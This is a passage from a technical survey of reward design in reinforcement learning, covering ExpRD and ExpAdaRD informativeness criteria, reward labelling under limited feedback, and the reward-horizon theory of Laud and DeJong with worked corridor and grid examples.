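The hand-made reward left the learner stuck with a suboptimal policy. In at least one state, the best policy under this reward lost 4.84 of the original long-run value, in a task whose largest reward is 10. This is the same loophole as with the corridor's bonus of 0.3. Ignoring random moves, a learner that forever steps through a doorway for a reward of 1 and back for nothing earns 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, which is more than the goal is worth. ExpRD avoided the problem on the same five squares. A direct check of its rewards also found no loss of original value, so the loophole with ties did not occur here.

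Designers who let a language model write the reward face a similar risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A bonus given once per milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which path is best, and a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes.

The table also quantifies the trade-off between sparse and informative rewards. ExpRD, with rewards in only six states, reduced the episodes needed for 95% from 20,570 to 822, a factor of 25. Shaping with V⋆ needed 15 episodes but used rewards in all 49 states.

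Placement mattered as much as number, so the number of rewarded states is by itself a poor guide to difficulty. The two ExpRD rewards with six states differ only in whether the extra five were chosen by the greedy algorithm or by hand, and the learner needed 17 times as many episodes to reach 95% with the hand-picked squares. The algorithm also selected doorways, though nothing in its input marked them as important. In the pursuit model of Vastola and Rajan, the exponential slowdown likewise depends on how far the learner's initial endpoint is from the target, relative to the width of the rewarded region, so a few rewards can be enough if the learner already comes close to them.

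### A key on a line

The concave problem has one variable for every state-action pair, so it can't be used for very large tasks. For these, Devidze and colleagues group similar states, design rewards for the groups and give each state its group's reward.

They tested this on a line from 0 to 1, where the learner had to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and carry it to a goal between 0.9 and 1. ExpRD divided the line into 20 segments, each with and without the key, for a total of 40 groups. The Q-learner used 100 segments. It failed to learn under the original reward but learned under ExpRD's rewards, including a version limited to five groups. That version gave a large reward for picking up the key, though nobody had marked this as a subgoal. Devidze repeated the test with 200 segments and with a policy-gradient learner that used a neural network and the exact position. The designed rewards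 again helped substantially, though somewhat less with the neural network.

The theory behind the grouping is much weaker than these results. If rewards within a group differ by at most ε_R and the transition probabilities to other groups differ by at most ε_T in total, a policy that is optimal under the designed reward loses at most

2ε_R / (1 − γ)² + γ · ε_T · R_max / (2(1 − γ)³)

of the original value, given a further condition on how well the groups preserve the transitions. With the experiment's γ of 0.95 and R_max of 10, this comes to 800ε_R + 38,000ε_T. The largest possible return is 10, so the bound is informative only if ε_T is below about 0.00026.

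### How far the score predicts speed

In the four rooms, higher scores mostly went with faster learning, and Devidze calls the score a useful indicator of convergence, but there were exceptions. Shaping with the hand-made values scored lower than ExpRD with a budget of five (−0.0797 against −0.0709) but reached 95% in 146 episodes instead of 822. The hand-made reward scored higher than the original but never reached 95%, because the score does not measure invariance, which is left to a separate constraint. Learning speed differed by a factor of six between two reward functions with a perfect score. The ranking by speed also depends on the threshold. ExpRD with the hand-picked squares reached 25% sooner than ExpRD with a budget of three, but reached 95% much later.

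The scores in the table come from a variant of the criterion. It averages over states and horizons, uses each state's smallest original long-run gap as the threshold, and, as printed in the thesis, counts only the suboptimal action with the smallest shortfall. A state with three suboptimal actions can therefore get a perfect score when only one of them has a gap that meets the threshold. The proof for the plain sum also does not carry over to this variant, because a maximum of concave functions need not be concave. Devidze also tried versions that sum over all suboptimal actions, versions with linear and exponential functions in place of the hinge, and other sets of horizons. The designed rewards remained effective, so the result is unlikely to depend on one formula.

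The score also depends on the scale of the rewards, which is a more basic difficulty. With H = {0, 1}, halving every reward in the V⋆-shaped corridor lowers the score from 0 to −0.5878, and dividing every reward by four lowers it to −0.8817, well below the −0.6246 of the original reward. Yet a greedy Q-learner that starts from a table of zeros makes the same choices at all three scales, since every entry in its table shrinks by the same factor. ExpRD's own constraints exclude these shrunken rewards, because their long-run gaps are smaller than the original ones, but the problem returns when someone uses the score to compare reward functions from different sources.

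The designer needs the optimal values to set the thresholds and the constraints, just as V⋆-shaping needs them. Devidze and colleagues answer that their designer is a teacher who already knows the task, and that approximate values can replace exact ones if the constraints are adapted. This is reasonable for a training simulator, where the teacher knows the solution and the student does not. It helps less with a task that nobody has solved, although the line experiment shows that values from a coarse model can be good enough.

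No theorem connects the score to the number of steps or episodes a learner needs. The guarantee for the greedy algorithm applies to the score itself, and the evidence for faster learning comes from two small navigation tasks. The score also does not account for the learner's current policy. Devidze and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a criterion that depends on that policy.

### Which rewards are worth paying for

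Choosing where a few rewards would help most is also a problem when the rewards already exist but are expensive to obtain. For example, a laboratory can generate millions of candidate drugs but test only a few. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using fixed records of a learner's moves that contained no rewards. A strategy chose B states, the experimenters revealed the true rewards there, and an algorithm learned a policy from the records, treating every other reward as zero.

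Trying every set of states is impractical beyond small tasks, since 50 states allow about 126 trillion sets of 25. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore also used a greedy method, much like ExpRD's, that adds one state at a time. Their method trains a policy for each candidate and measures its return, instead of calculating a score as ExpRD does. This tests usefulness directly but requires an evaluator that can measure how good each trial policy is.

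On a 16-state graph with 30% of the states labelled, the greedy method and exhaustive search both reached the full return of 8, while choosing states at random gave 4.6. Without an evaluator, no simple rule was best in every environment. In two rooms joined by a single doorway, with half the states labelled, random choice achieved an average return of 0.72 out of 1. Choosing states in proportion to how often they appeared in the records achieved 0.18, because the doorway rarely appeared. On a grid beside a cliff, with 30% labelled, random choice scored −1,275, much worse than the −93 from choosing states that the current policy visited.

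The best sets included the goal and other states that kept the learner on a good path. Where moves had random outcomes, they also included states near that path, from which the learner could recover. They included traps early on, so that the learner would avoid them. ExpRD's doorways fit the same description.

A reward function that is good for trial-and-error learning can be a bad choice when only a few states can be labelled. In the corridor's original reward, one label in state 4 is enough, because all other rewards are zero. With the V⋆-shaped reward, the algorithm needs all four labels. In any unlabelled state, moving left looks as good as moving right until a penalty further back makes it look worse. Labelling differs from trial and error because the records already contain every move, so the learner never has to explore to find its first reward.

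In a follow-up, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, kept the revealed rewards and used them to train a model that predicts the missing ones. For tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they proved that the learned policy's loss is, with high probability, at most

(a term fixed by the records) + (2α / (1 − γ)) · √(the average of σ² over the states and actions of an optimal policy).

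Here σ measures how uncertain the model is about a reward, and α sets the width of the confidence interval. More labels can't reduce the first term. They help most in places an optimal policy would visit and where the model is still unsure, so uncertainty about rewards does little harm in places no good policy visits.

Nobody knows in advance which states an optimal policy will visit, so their method, SURE, estimates this from the current policy. It prioritises states that are both uncertain and likely to lead to states that currently look valuable. In two mazes, a two-room task and a simulated running robot, SURE needed labels for between 0.15% and 3.17% of the states to reach 95% of the return available with full labelling. In the larger maze it needed 0.15%, compared with 2.88% for random choice and 2.79% for choosing by uncertainty alone. The likelihood of leading to valuable states was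 the more useful signal in the mazes, while uncertainty was more useful for the robot.

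## Informativeness relative to what the learner already does

ExpRD designs a reward function once and keeps it throughout training, but the learner changes. In the corridor, a penalty for moving left from state 4 helps a learner that turns back there half the time. Once the learner no longer turns back there, it never receives the penalty, and a designer who can place only a few rewards would do better to put one where the learner still makes mistakes. Under a fixed score, the penalty counts as equally informative in both cases.

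The policy-dependent criterion that Devidze and colleagues introduced in 2024 is part of ExpAdaRD, a framework that works in rounds. In each round, an expert who knows the task chooses the reward function that scores highest on this criterion for the learner's current policy, and the learner then updates its policy with that reward function.

### From one update to a formula

The definition starts from a test that scores a candidate reward function by how well the learner's policy performs after one update with it. Choosing a reward function this way is a bi-level problem, because the designer's choice depends on the outcome of the learner's own optimization.

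Performance here means performance in the expert's judgement. The expert's advantage for an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q and V are the values of the expert's policy under the original reward. For an optimal expert, this is minus the long-run gap. Devidze and colleagues average A over the states the expert visits and the actions the learner would take in them, so the best possible result is 0 and mistakes push it below.

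Scoring every candidate this way would mean running the learning algorithm once for each. To avoid that, they worked out the result for one simple learner. It keeps a number θ(s, a) for every state and action and chooses actions by the soft-max rule,

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / (the sum of exp θ(s, b) over all actions b).

It then takes one policy-gradient step of size α, judging each action by the immediate reward and the next h rewards. These h-step values assume that after the first action the learner follows its current policy, whereas the h-step gaps in the earlier sections assumed that it behaves optimally.

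The step changes θ(s, a) by

α · d_L(s) · π(a | s) · A_R(s, a).

Here d_L(s) is how often the learner visits state s, and A_R(s, a) is the h-step value of action a under the candidate reward, minus the learner's average h-step value in that state. Performance, in turn, responds to a small change in θ(s, a) at the rate

d_E(s) · π(a | s) · [A(s, a) − Ā(s)],

where d_E(s) is how often the expert visits the state and Ā(s) is the average of A over the learner's current choices. Multiplying the change by the rate and adding up over all states and actions gives the approximate improvement from one update. Without the constant α, this is the criterion:

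I(R) = the sum over s and a of d_E(s) · d_L(s) · π(a | s)² · [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] · A_R(s, a).

A state counts only if both the expert and the learner visit it. The learner's action probability enters twice because an action the learner rarely tries gets a small update, and its probability then barely responds to that update. The bracket is positive for actions the expert rates above the learner's current behaviour, and the last factor is positive for actions the candidate reward favours. A reward function therefore scores well when it favours actions that would improve on the learner's current behaviour.

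In their experiments, Devidze and colleagues counted only the immediate reward (h = 0), so A_R(s, a) is R(s, a) minus the learner's average reward in the state. They argue that a short horizon leads to stronger reward signals and makes the criterion easier to compute. For a mixed group of learners, they suggest summing the criterion over several horizons.

### An undecided learner and one that is nearly right

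In state 4 of the corridor, moving left has a long-run gap of 0.19. Suppose the learner moves right with probability p, and the reward for moving right exceeds the reward for moving left by D. Leaving out the visit frequencies, the criterion for this state comes to

2p²(1 − p)² · 0.19 · D.

The original reward has D = 1. The result is 0.0238 for an undecided learner (p = 0.5) and 0.00086, about 28 times less, for a learner that already moves right 95% of the time. An actual update with α = 1 confirms the approximation. The undecided learner's probability of moving right rises from 0.5 to 0.622, which improves its performance by 0.0233. The other learner's probability rises from 0.95 to 0.954, which improves its performance by 0.0008.

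The formula is symmetric, so a learner that moves right only 5% of the time also scores 0.00086, although it has far more to learn. The low score is accurate for a soft-max learner, which is slow to abandon a wrong action it almost always takes. But a teacher who uses this score to place rewards would neglect the learner's worst mistakes as well as those it has nearly stopped making.

Visit frequencies also affect where a reward helps most. A learner that chooses each action by coin toss visits states 1 to 4 an average of 8, 6, 4 and 2 times per episode, while the expert visits each once. The table shows the criterion's value for a reward difference of 1 in a single state.

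| State | Long-run gap of moving left | Undecided learner | Learner that moves right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0729 | 0.073 | 0.00037 |
| 2 | 0.1539 | 0.115 | 0.00077 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.00085 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.048 | 0.00090 |

State 2 is the best place for the undecided learner because that learner spends so much time there. The learner that is nearly right passes through every state about once, so the best place for it is state 4, where a mistake does the most harm.

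With a longer horizon, informativeness also depends on the learner's skill in later states, so a distant reward becomes more informative as the learner gets better at the steps in between. At h = 1, moving right in state 3 starts to have a higher value under the original reward, but only to the extent that the learner then leaves from state 4. The difference is 0.45 for the undecided learner and 0.855 for the other.

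Doubling every reward doubles the criterion. This makes sense for a policy-gradient learner, since doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the step size. It also means that the V⋆-shaped reward, which no reward function could beat under the fixed score, can now be beaten. For the undecided learner it scores 0.0467, slightly less than the original reward's 0.0475. If the designer scales it up until its largest reward difference is also 1, it scores 0.246. Reward functions can therefore be compared fairly only under a common limit on their size.

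ExpAdaRD again needs a separate constraint to ensure invariance. Every action's long-run gap, measured against the expert's policy, must be at least as large as it was under the original reward. This constraint also covers tied actions, so it closes the loophole in ExpRD's constraint.

### A guarantee for a short-sighted learner

Devidze and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the learner reaches the target policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. In this setting, the expert knows the advantages of an optimal policy exactly. Rewards cannot exceed R_max in absolute value, but there are no structural or invariance constraints. The learner starts by choosing actions at random and, in each round, switches to the actions with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random.

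Because the criterion is linear in the rewards, the best choice sets every reward to one of its limits. When the learner chooses at random among several actions, those with above-average advantage get R_max and those with below-average advantage get −R_max. The learner drops the second group, which raises the average advantage, so the next round removes more actions. Suppose a state has four actions whose long-run gaps are 0, 1, 4 and 16. The average gap is 5.25, so the first round removes only the action with gap 16. The average gap then falls to about 1.7, so the second round removes the action with gap 4, and the third removes the action with gap 1. If the gaps were 0, 1, 1 and 1, one round would be enough.

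The proof depends on two conditions that the theorem doesn't state. First, both the expert and the learner must keep visiting every state, because the proof treats each state separately and ignores visit frequencies. Second, an action the learner has dropped must keep its reward of −R_max. Once the learner never takes an action, the criterion no longer depends on that action's reward, and the proof's general rule gives R_max in such a tie. That would put the dropped action level with the best one, and the learner would go back to choosing between them at random. The designer can prevent this by leaving the rewards of dropped actions unchanged.

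The theorem also doesn't show that adapting the reward is faster than a good fixed design. The same short-sighted learner would act optimally after a single round if given the V⋆-shaped reward, scaled down to fit the limit. An adaptive criterion is more useful when constraints rule out such a reward, and the experiments tested that case.

### Two navigation experiments

Room is a four-room grid like the one used for ExpRD, with the same goal reward and discount factor but a 5% chance of a random move and episodes of at most 30 steps. The grid was divided into nine 3 × 3 blocks plus the goal square. The designer had to give every square in a block the same reward for a given action, which left 40 numbers to choose.

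The learner used a simple policy-gradient method with one parameter for each state and action. Devidze and colleagues compared four reward designs, always measuring performance by the original reward:

- the original reward;
- a reward that met the constraints but was not chosen for informativeness;
- ExpRD's fixed design;
- ExpAdaRD's changing design.

They tested a single learner that started by choosing actions at random, and then a group with five different starting policies, each with a 0.5 probability of choosing a suboptimal action at various doorways. Averaged over 40 runs, learners approached optimal behaviour significantly faster with ExpAdaRD's rewards than with any of the other three. The advantage was larger in the mixed group, as one would expect if it came from fitting the reward to the learner.

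LineK is a version of the earlier key task with a chain of separate locations instead of a continuous line. A five-node decision tree determined which states shared a reward, and the varied starting policies chose suboptimal actions with probability 0.7 in various states. Over 30 runs, ExpAdaRD again did best, both with a single learner and with a mixed group.

Comparing ExpAdaRD with ExpRD tests the criterion more directly than comparing it with the original reward alone, because ExpRD worked under the same constraints. Reward size may still explain part of the difference, since ExpAdaRD quickly assigned large rewards in Room, and larger rewards make a policy-gradient learner take larger steps. Devidze and colleagues describe no control for this, such as a fixed reward of matching size. Both tasks are also small, and no learner started out nearly certain of a wrong action, which is the case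 where the criterion gives the least weight to correcting the error.

### Why not simply show the solution?

An expert who knows the optimal policy could demonstrate it for the learner to copy. For the programs in these experiments, that would probably be simpler than redesigning their rewards every few episodes.

The theorem suggests one reply, because it also covers imperfect experts. The learner ends up choosing the actions with the highest advantage over the expert's policy, which can be better than the expert's own actions. In the corridor, an expert that chooses its direction by coin toss still has values that rise from 0.27 in state 1 to 0.71 in state 4, so moving right has the higher advantage in every state. A learner that copied this expert would also move at random, while the theorem's learner would always move right. The reply is limited, though, because an expert who can calculate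 those advantages could work out the better policy and demonstrate that instead.

The uses that Devidze and colleagues had in mind in 2021, especially teaching people, provide a better reply. A student who copies the answer to a programming puzzle may not learn how to solve the next one, whereas points for useful steps leave the student to find the solution. And where engineers have already specified a robot's task through subgoals, the reward can follow those subgoals. But neither experiment included people, and a teacher needs more information to use the 2024 criterion than the fixed one. The 2024 criterion depends on the probability of each of the learner's actions, which a teacher can only estimate from a student's behaviour.

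Such estimates can go wrong. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) studies a designer who infers a learner's reward function from its behaviour to predict its policy. The designer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the inferred reward contains an extra potential-based term, because such a term doesn't change the optimal policy. But the term matters if the environment's transitions later change, because the average potential of the next state then changes too. In a synthetic test where the learner's true reward was zero everywhere, the proposed method removed the extra term. A baseline that relied on a single estimated reward kept it and failed to reach the best result.

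When no expert is available, the learner can use ExploRS, which Devidze describes. The learner designs its own rewards from experience and adds a bonus for exploration. The bonus is essential when rewards are rare, because a learner that has never received a reward has no basis for designing new ones. Devidze proves this for a simplified chain with the goal n₁ states to one side of the start and n₂ states on the other. Without the bonus, the expected learning time is at least 2^(n₁ − 1), whether or not the learner designs its own rewards. It is n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) with the bonus alone and at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 with both. For n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40, these values are about 524,000, 1,240 and 62.

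### Rewards that keep changing

ExpAdaRD changes the reward function as the learner trains. Even if each reward function has the right optimal policy, the learner isn't guaranteed to converge. Devidze and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that there is little theory about it.

As a precaution, they updated the policy every two episodes and the reward only every five. Changing the reward every 100 or 1,000 episodes instead reduced the variance of the results without affecting overall performance. Slower changes therefore seem safer, at least on small tasks, and most of the benefit does not seem to depend on following the learner closely.

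A learner that designs its own rewards also risks reinforcing whatever it finds first. Devidze tested this on a version of LineK with a small reward of 0.01 for reaching the goal without the correct key. Three methods that designed rewards from experience without an exploration bonus did worse than the original reward, while ExploRS still did best.

In a 2026 survey of twelve families of adaptive methods, Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the rate of reward change and the stability of learning as unresolved. The classical guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma finds limited guidance on using changing rewards with neural networks, or with learners that train repeatedly on stored experience. Stored steps may carry rewards from several earlier versions of the design, so the learner can be training on an unintended mixture of rewards.

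Other recent work keeps the two-level structure but judges the policy at the end of training instead of after one update. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates reward shaping as a problem in which the learner finds the optimal policy for the original reward plus an added one, and the designer adjusts the added reward so that this policy does well on the original task. Taken literally, this formulation doesn't measure learning speed. With no added reward, the learner already finds the optimal policy for the original task, so an added reward can improve the outcome only if training stops early, as it does in practice. The one-update criterion makes that limit on training explicit.

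The end-of-training version is more useful when the training environments differ from those the learner will face later. A policy that is optimal in training may do poorly elsewhere, so the original reward is not necessarily the best one to train with. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy with a shaped reward on one set of environments and adjusts the shaping according to the policy's validation score.

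Designers can also adapt rewards to the learner just to save computation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Reward Modeling for Expensive-to-Evaluate Systems*, Su, Zheng and colleagues replace a reward that is slow to calculate with fast neural-network estimates, which they keep refitting to the part of the environment the learner is currently exploring. These estimates follow the learner's policy, as ExpAdaRD's rewards do, but they are meant to reproduce the original reward accurately in that part of the environment, not to provide a more informative one.

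## The reward horizon: how many steps must be solved to pick the right action

In ExpRD and ExpAdaRD, the designer chooses how many future rewards to count when judging an action. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, treated this number as a property of the task. Their reward horizon is the number of steps a learner must look ahead before the rewards it sees are enough to pick the right action. A good shaping reward speeds learning by shortening this horizon, which was an early formal explanation of why shaping works.

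### The definition, and why it includes noise

The critical region is the set of states that the optimal policy can reach from the start. A learner that acts well in those states does well overall, whatever it would do elsewhere. On a 100 × 100 grid without slips, where the optimal policy follows a shortest path between opposite corners, the critical region contains only 199 of the 10,000 squares.

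The sub-problem of length H at a state is the same task, started from that state and stopped after H actions. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest return over those H actions. When H = 1, only the immediate reward counts, so this case corresponds to h = 0 in the optimality gaps.

The variance-mean ratio compares the best policy in a sub-problem with a competitor:

√(σ⋆² + σ_c²) / (μ⋆ − μ_c)

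Here μ⋆ and μ_c are the average returns of the two policies, and σ⋆ and σ_c are the standard deviations of those returns. The ratio is small when the best policy's average return is higher than the other's by a margin that is large relative to the standard deviations.

A task has reward horizon H if it meets two conditions:

1. In every state of the critical region, solving the sub-problem of length H gives the optimal first action, up to a chosen small chance of error.
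2. The variance-mean ratio stays below some bound in all these sub-problems and for all competitors.

The first condition alone would count a signal as informative even if nobody could detect it in practice. In the corridor shaped with V⋆, moving left from state 4 earns 0.19 less than moving right. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward. Moving right is still better on average, but the ratio is √2 / 0.19, or about 7.4. To pick the better of two actions with probability 1 − δ, a learner must try each about (z · ratio)² times, where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. It therefore needs about 150 tries of each action in state 4, and about 1,000 in state 1, where the gap is smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.1, two tries of each are enough in state 4.

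Unlike ExpRD's score, the ratio doesn't change when a designer doubles every reward. But the second condition requires only some finite bound, so H means little without the size of that bound. Bahrpeyma summarises the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, which describes the delay but doesn't explicitly mention the noise.

The ratio also has a flaw, because it is infinite when two policies in a sub-problem have equal average returns, even if both start with the same correct action. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) drops the ratio and instead requires any action within ε of the best over H steps to be within 2ε of the best in the long run, again up to a small chance of error. Near-ties no longer matter, but the horizon now depends on ε. With ε = 0.1, the original corridor has a horizon of 1, because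 no single mistake lowers the return by more than 0.19, which is within 2ε. A learner that repeats the same mistake forever still loses all the reward. Laud's bound avoids this by using a much stricter tolerance for single states than for the whole policy.

### Horizons in the corridor

The optimal policy passes through all four states, so the critical region is the entire corridor. Nothing is random, so only the first condition matters.

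| Reward function | Reward horizon |
|---|---|
| Original | 4 |
| Shaped with V⋆ | 1 |
| Shaped with the state numbers | 17 |

Under the original reward, a learner in state 1 needs four moves to reach the exit. If it plans fewer than four steps ahead, every plan from that state earns 0, so moving right scores the same as moving left. With V⋆ as the potential, the one-step gap equals the long-run gap, so planning one step ahead is enough to pick the best action in this or any other task.

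Using the state numbers as the potential makes the horizon four times as long, although they seem to reward progress. As with a time limit, stopping after H steps leaves behind the term γᴴΦ(last state), so a learner that solves the sub-problem can gain by finishing in a high-potential state. From state 4, leaving adds 1, while staying inside and finishing in state 4 adds 4 × 0.9ᴴ, which is still 1.02 at H = 13. From state 1, leaving adds only 0.729, so staying inside looks better up to H = 16. Up to that point, a plan that begins by bumping into the wall does as well as one that begins by moving right.

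The optimality gap in state 4 reached its correct value much sooner, at h = 2, because it is calculated assuming optimal behaviour after the first action, and optimal behaviour never exploits the end of the window. The reward horizon is defined without this assumption, so it suits a learner that does not yet know the optimal policy.

### An algorithm that uses the horizon

Laud and DeJong proved their bound for an algorithm they designed for the purpose, HORIZON_LEARN, which receives H as an input. It works forward from the start:

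1. In a state it has not yet settled, it tries one of the policies for the sub-problem of length H.
2. Once it has tried every such policy often enough, it fixes the first action of the policy with the highest average return and marks the state as known.
3. In a known state, it takes the fixed action, which leads it further along the critical region.
4. It stops after enough consecutive episodes that pass only through known states.

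States far from the optimal path never become known, and the algorithm doesn't need them. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of episodes grows in proportion to

|CR| · N · VMR² / p,

plus the episodes needed to confirm the finished policy. |CR| is the number of states that must become known, VMR is the bound on the variance-mean ratio, and p is the chance of reaching the least likely of these states in an episode. N is the number of policies in a sub-problem. The total number of states in the task does not appear. With its logarithm, the dependence on the critical region is |CR| · ln |CR|, slightly more than linear.

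That last claim needs a caveat, because p can also depend on the size of the region. An episode of at most L actions can visit at most L of these states, so p is no larger than L / |CR|. If randomness leads the optimal policy to many different states across episodes, 1/p also grows with the region, and the amount of learning needed becomes roughly quadratic in the region's size.

The exponential comes from N. In a deterministic task, a policy for H steps is just a sequence of H actions, so two actions give 2ᴴ policies. If each action can lead to k different states, Laud and DeJong put the number at kᴴ⁻¹ · |A|ᴴ, where |A| is the number of actions. This formula counts sequences of actions and outcomes. A policy, however, can respond differently to each outcome, so the true number is larger from H = 3 onwards:

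| H | Two actions, deterministic | Two outcomes per action, by their formula | Two outcomes per action, true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | 512 | about 2.1 billion |

At H = 3, for example, a policy specifies one choice for the first step, two for the second (one for each possible outcome of the first) and four for the third. With two options each, these seven choices allow 2⁷ = 128 policies. An algorithm that tested each policy separately would exceed the stated bound. An algorithm can avoid most of this testing by reusing trials, since each trial provides evidence about every policy that would have acted the same way.

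In the corridor, HORIZON_LEARN needs up to 16 trials in each of the four states under the original reward, or 64 trials of up to four moves each. Under the V⋆-shaped reward it needs eight single moves. The simple Q-learner took 46 steps on average with the original reward, so HORIZON_LEARN is useful mainly for the proof. It also requires knowing H. Laud suggests trying H = 1, 2, 3, ..., which multiplies the learning time by at most the true horizon but requires an outside test of whether the policy is good enough.

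### A walking robot and a large grid

Laud and DeJong tested whether the idea extends to an ordinary learner by using Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker. The learner tried to cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time, about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping function that had worked well before and changed only how often the learner received shaping rewards. Three groups received the average of the shaping rewards over each interval of 1, 5 or 15 actions, delivered at the end of the interval. A fourth group received no shaping. Each learning curve averaged ten runs.

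| Shaping signal | Episodes until the average distance reached 11 metres |
|---|---|
| Every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Learning slowed as the signal became less frequent, as the theory suggests. But Laud and DeJong did not measure the reward horizon. They assumed it equalled the interval between rewards, reasoning that a shaping function this successful must give accurate feedback. The experiment also changed more than the delay. Giving the average reward once per interval cut the total shaping reward to a fifth or a fifteenth, and it combined the feedback on good and bad actions. The state as Laud describes it also contains only angles and speeds, so the learner could not tell when a reward was due.

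The theorem doesn't apply to this learner either, because Q-learning makes no explicit use of the horizon. The observed slowdown was also far milder than the bound for HORIZON_LEARN. With the 16 actions that Laud's thesis gives the walker, going from H = 1 to H = 5 multiplies the number of action sequences by 65,536, but the number of episodes less than doubled.

Laud offers a reason for this difference. On a grid with four directions, a learner can follow 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five moves, but these lead to at most 61 squares. In general, it can reach at most 2H² + 2H + 1 squares in H moves. A learner that stores what it knows by state, as Q-learning does, can combine evidence from all the sequences that pass through the same square.

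Laud then tested the effect of the horizon more directly on a slippery 100 × 100 grid, divided into bands H steps wide. Squares on the boundaries between bands had their true V⋆ as potential, and all others had the lowest V⋆ in their band. A learner therefore had to make at least H moves before it got useful information from the shaping, while the optimal policy stayed the same. Averaged over 100 runs, Q-learning took about 800,000 moves to converge at a horizon of 12 and about 3.5 million at 34. At the maximum horizon of 198, it did hardly better than without shaping. Wider bands also left fewer squares with their true value, so the potentials carried less information as the horizon grew. Even so, when the horizon almost tripled, learning took only about four times as many moves, an increase far smaller than exponential growth would produce.

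A Q-learner that used the original reward but started with these potentials in its Q-table would learn just as fast, by Wiewiora's equivalence, even though its reward horizon would be 198. The reward horizon, like the optimality gaps, can therefore predict learning speed only among learners with the same starting values.

A short horizon does not guarantee a good result either. The walker's shaping function was not potential-based. It penalised steps that deviated from a target size, so it gave immediate feedback whether or not the target was sensible. When Laud set the target too low, the learner quickly settled on a gait that covered about 3 metres, compared with about 12 without shaping. Laud therefore distinguishes a short horizon in the shaped task from one that also leads to good actions in the original task. The second condition is again the requirement of invariance.

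### Planning without counting states

A related result comes from planning, where a program uses a simulator to calculate what to do instead of learning by trial and error. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the computation required to choose a good action need not depend on the number of states, even if there are infinitely many.

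From the current state, their planner simulates each action m times, then does the same from every resulting state, down to depth H. It gives the states at the bottom a value of 0 and works back up, averaging over the m outcomes of each action and taking the best action at each state. Each decision takes about (|A| · m)ᴴ simulations. The tree covers only a tiny part of what could happen, but its averages are still accurate enough. Each simulated outcome helps evaluate many policies, a kind of reuse that HORIZON_LEARN lacks.

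The depth here has a different origin from the reward horizon. To come within ε of the optimal value, Kearns and colleagues set

H = log_γ [ε(1 − γ)³ / (4R_max)], rounded up,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. This is the point after which discounting makes all remaining rewards negligible. It does not depend on where the rewards are. For the corridor with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 101 steps under the original reward, although four would do. Under the V⋆-shaped reward, where one step would do, it gives 85, and only because the largest reward is smaller. The planner also needs a simulator that can start from any state, whereas HORIZON_LEARN has to get there by acting.

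Without further assumptions, the amount of search a planner needs to reliably do well grows exponentially with the horizon H. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth H in which one randomly chosen leaf holds the only reward. To do well reliably, a planner has to search a substantial share of the 2ᴴ leaves.

### Windows set by the chance of losing

Malik, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces*, looked for such an assumption in video games. They considered games in which a player can lose along the way and receives a reward of 1 only for reaching the end successfully. Such a game has an effective planning window of C if a player who has not yet lost could have guaranteed a win from its position C steps earlier. Mistakes therefore show up within C steps. In Pong, a player too far from the ball will miss it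 within a few steps. Malik and colleagues put C at no more than 15 for Pong games of at least 200 steps.

Their algorithm fixes the policy one time step at a time. At each step, it plays games that continue with random actions and chooses the policy least likely to lose within the window. The number of games it needs grows with |A|²ᶜ⁺² and does not depend on the number of states. With two actions and C = 15, that factor is about 4.3 billion, which is far smaller than the 2²⁰⁰ possible action sequences in a 200-step game but still too large to be practical. They also note that no algorithm can avoid an exponential dependence on C.

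Unlike the window, which depends on when the player loses, the reward horizon depends on when rewards arrive. In such a game the only reward comes at the end, so the reward horizon at the start is the length of the game. Ignoring noise, adding a penalty of 1 for losing reduces the horizon to at most C + 1. The penalty would give Malik and colleagues' algorithm no new information, because the algorithm already observes when the player has lost.

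Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that this assumption did not really hold in any of their 155 benchmark tasks. They instead defined a planning window from rewards, as the smallest W for which a learner acts optimally by comparing all sequences of W actions and ignoring every later reward. For a deterministic task with T steps per episode, T² · |A|ᵂ steps are enough to find an optimal policy. The window is close to Laud and DeJong's reward horizon without the noise. It ranked the benchmark tasks by difficulty reasonably well, though the predicted numbers of steps were far off.

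### Rewards beyond the window

All these methods ignore everything after the window when they choose an action. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which studies planning by language-model agents, proves a worst case. The agent repeatedly chooses between a good action and a decoy, and the good action's reward arrives one step after the agent's lookahead ends. Neither action gives any reward within the lookahead, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of the decoy gets no reward in the whole episode. The result depends on that tie-breaking rule, because an agent that tossed a coin would collect half the rewards on average.

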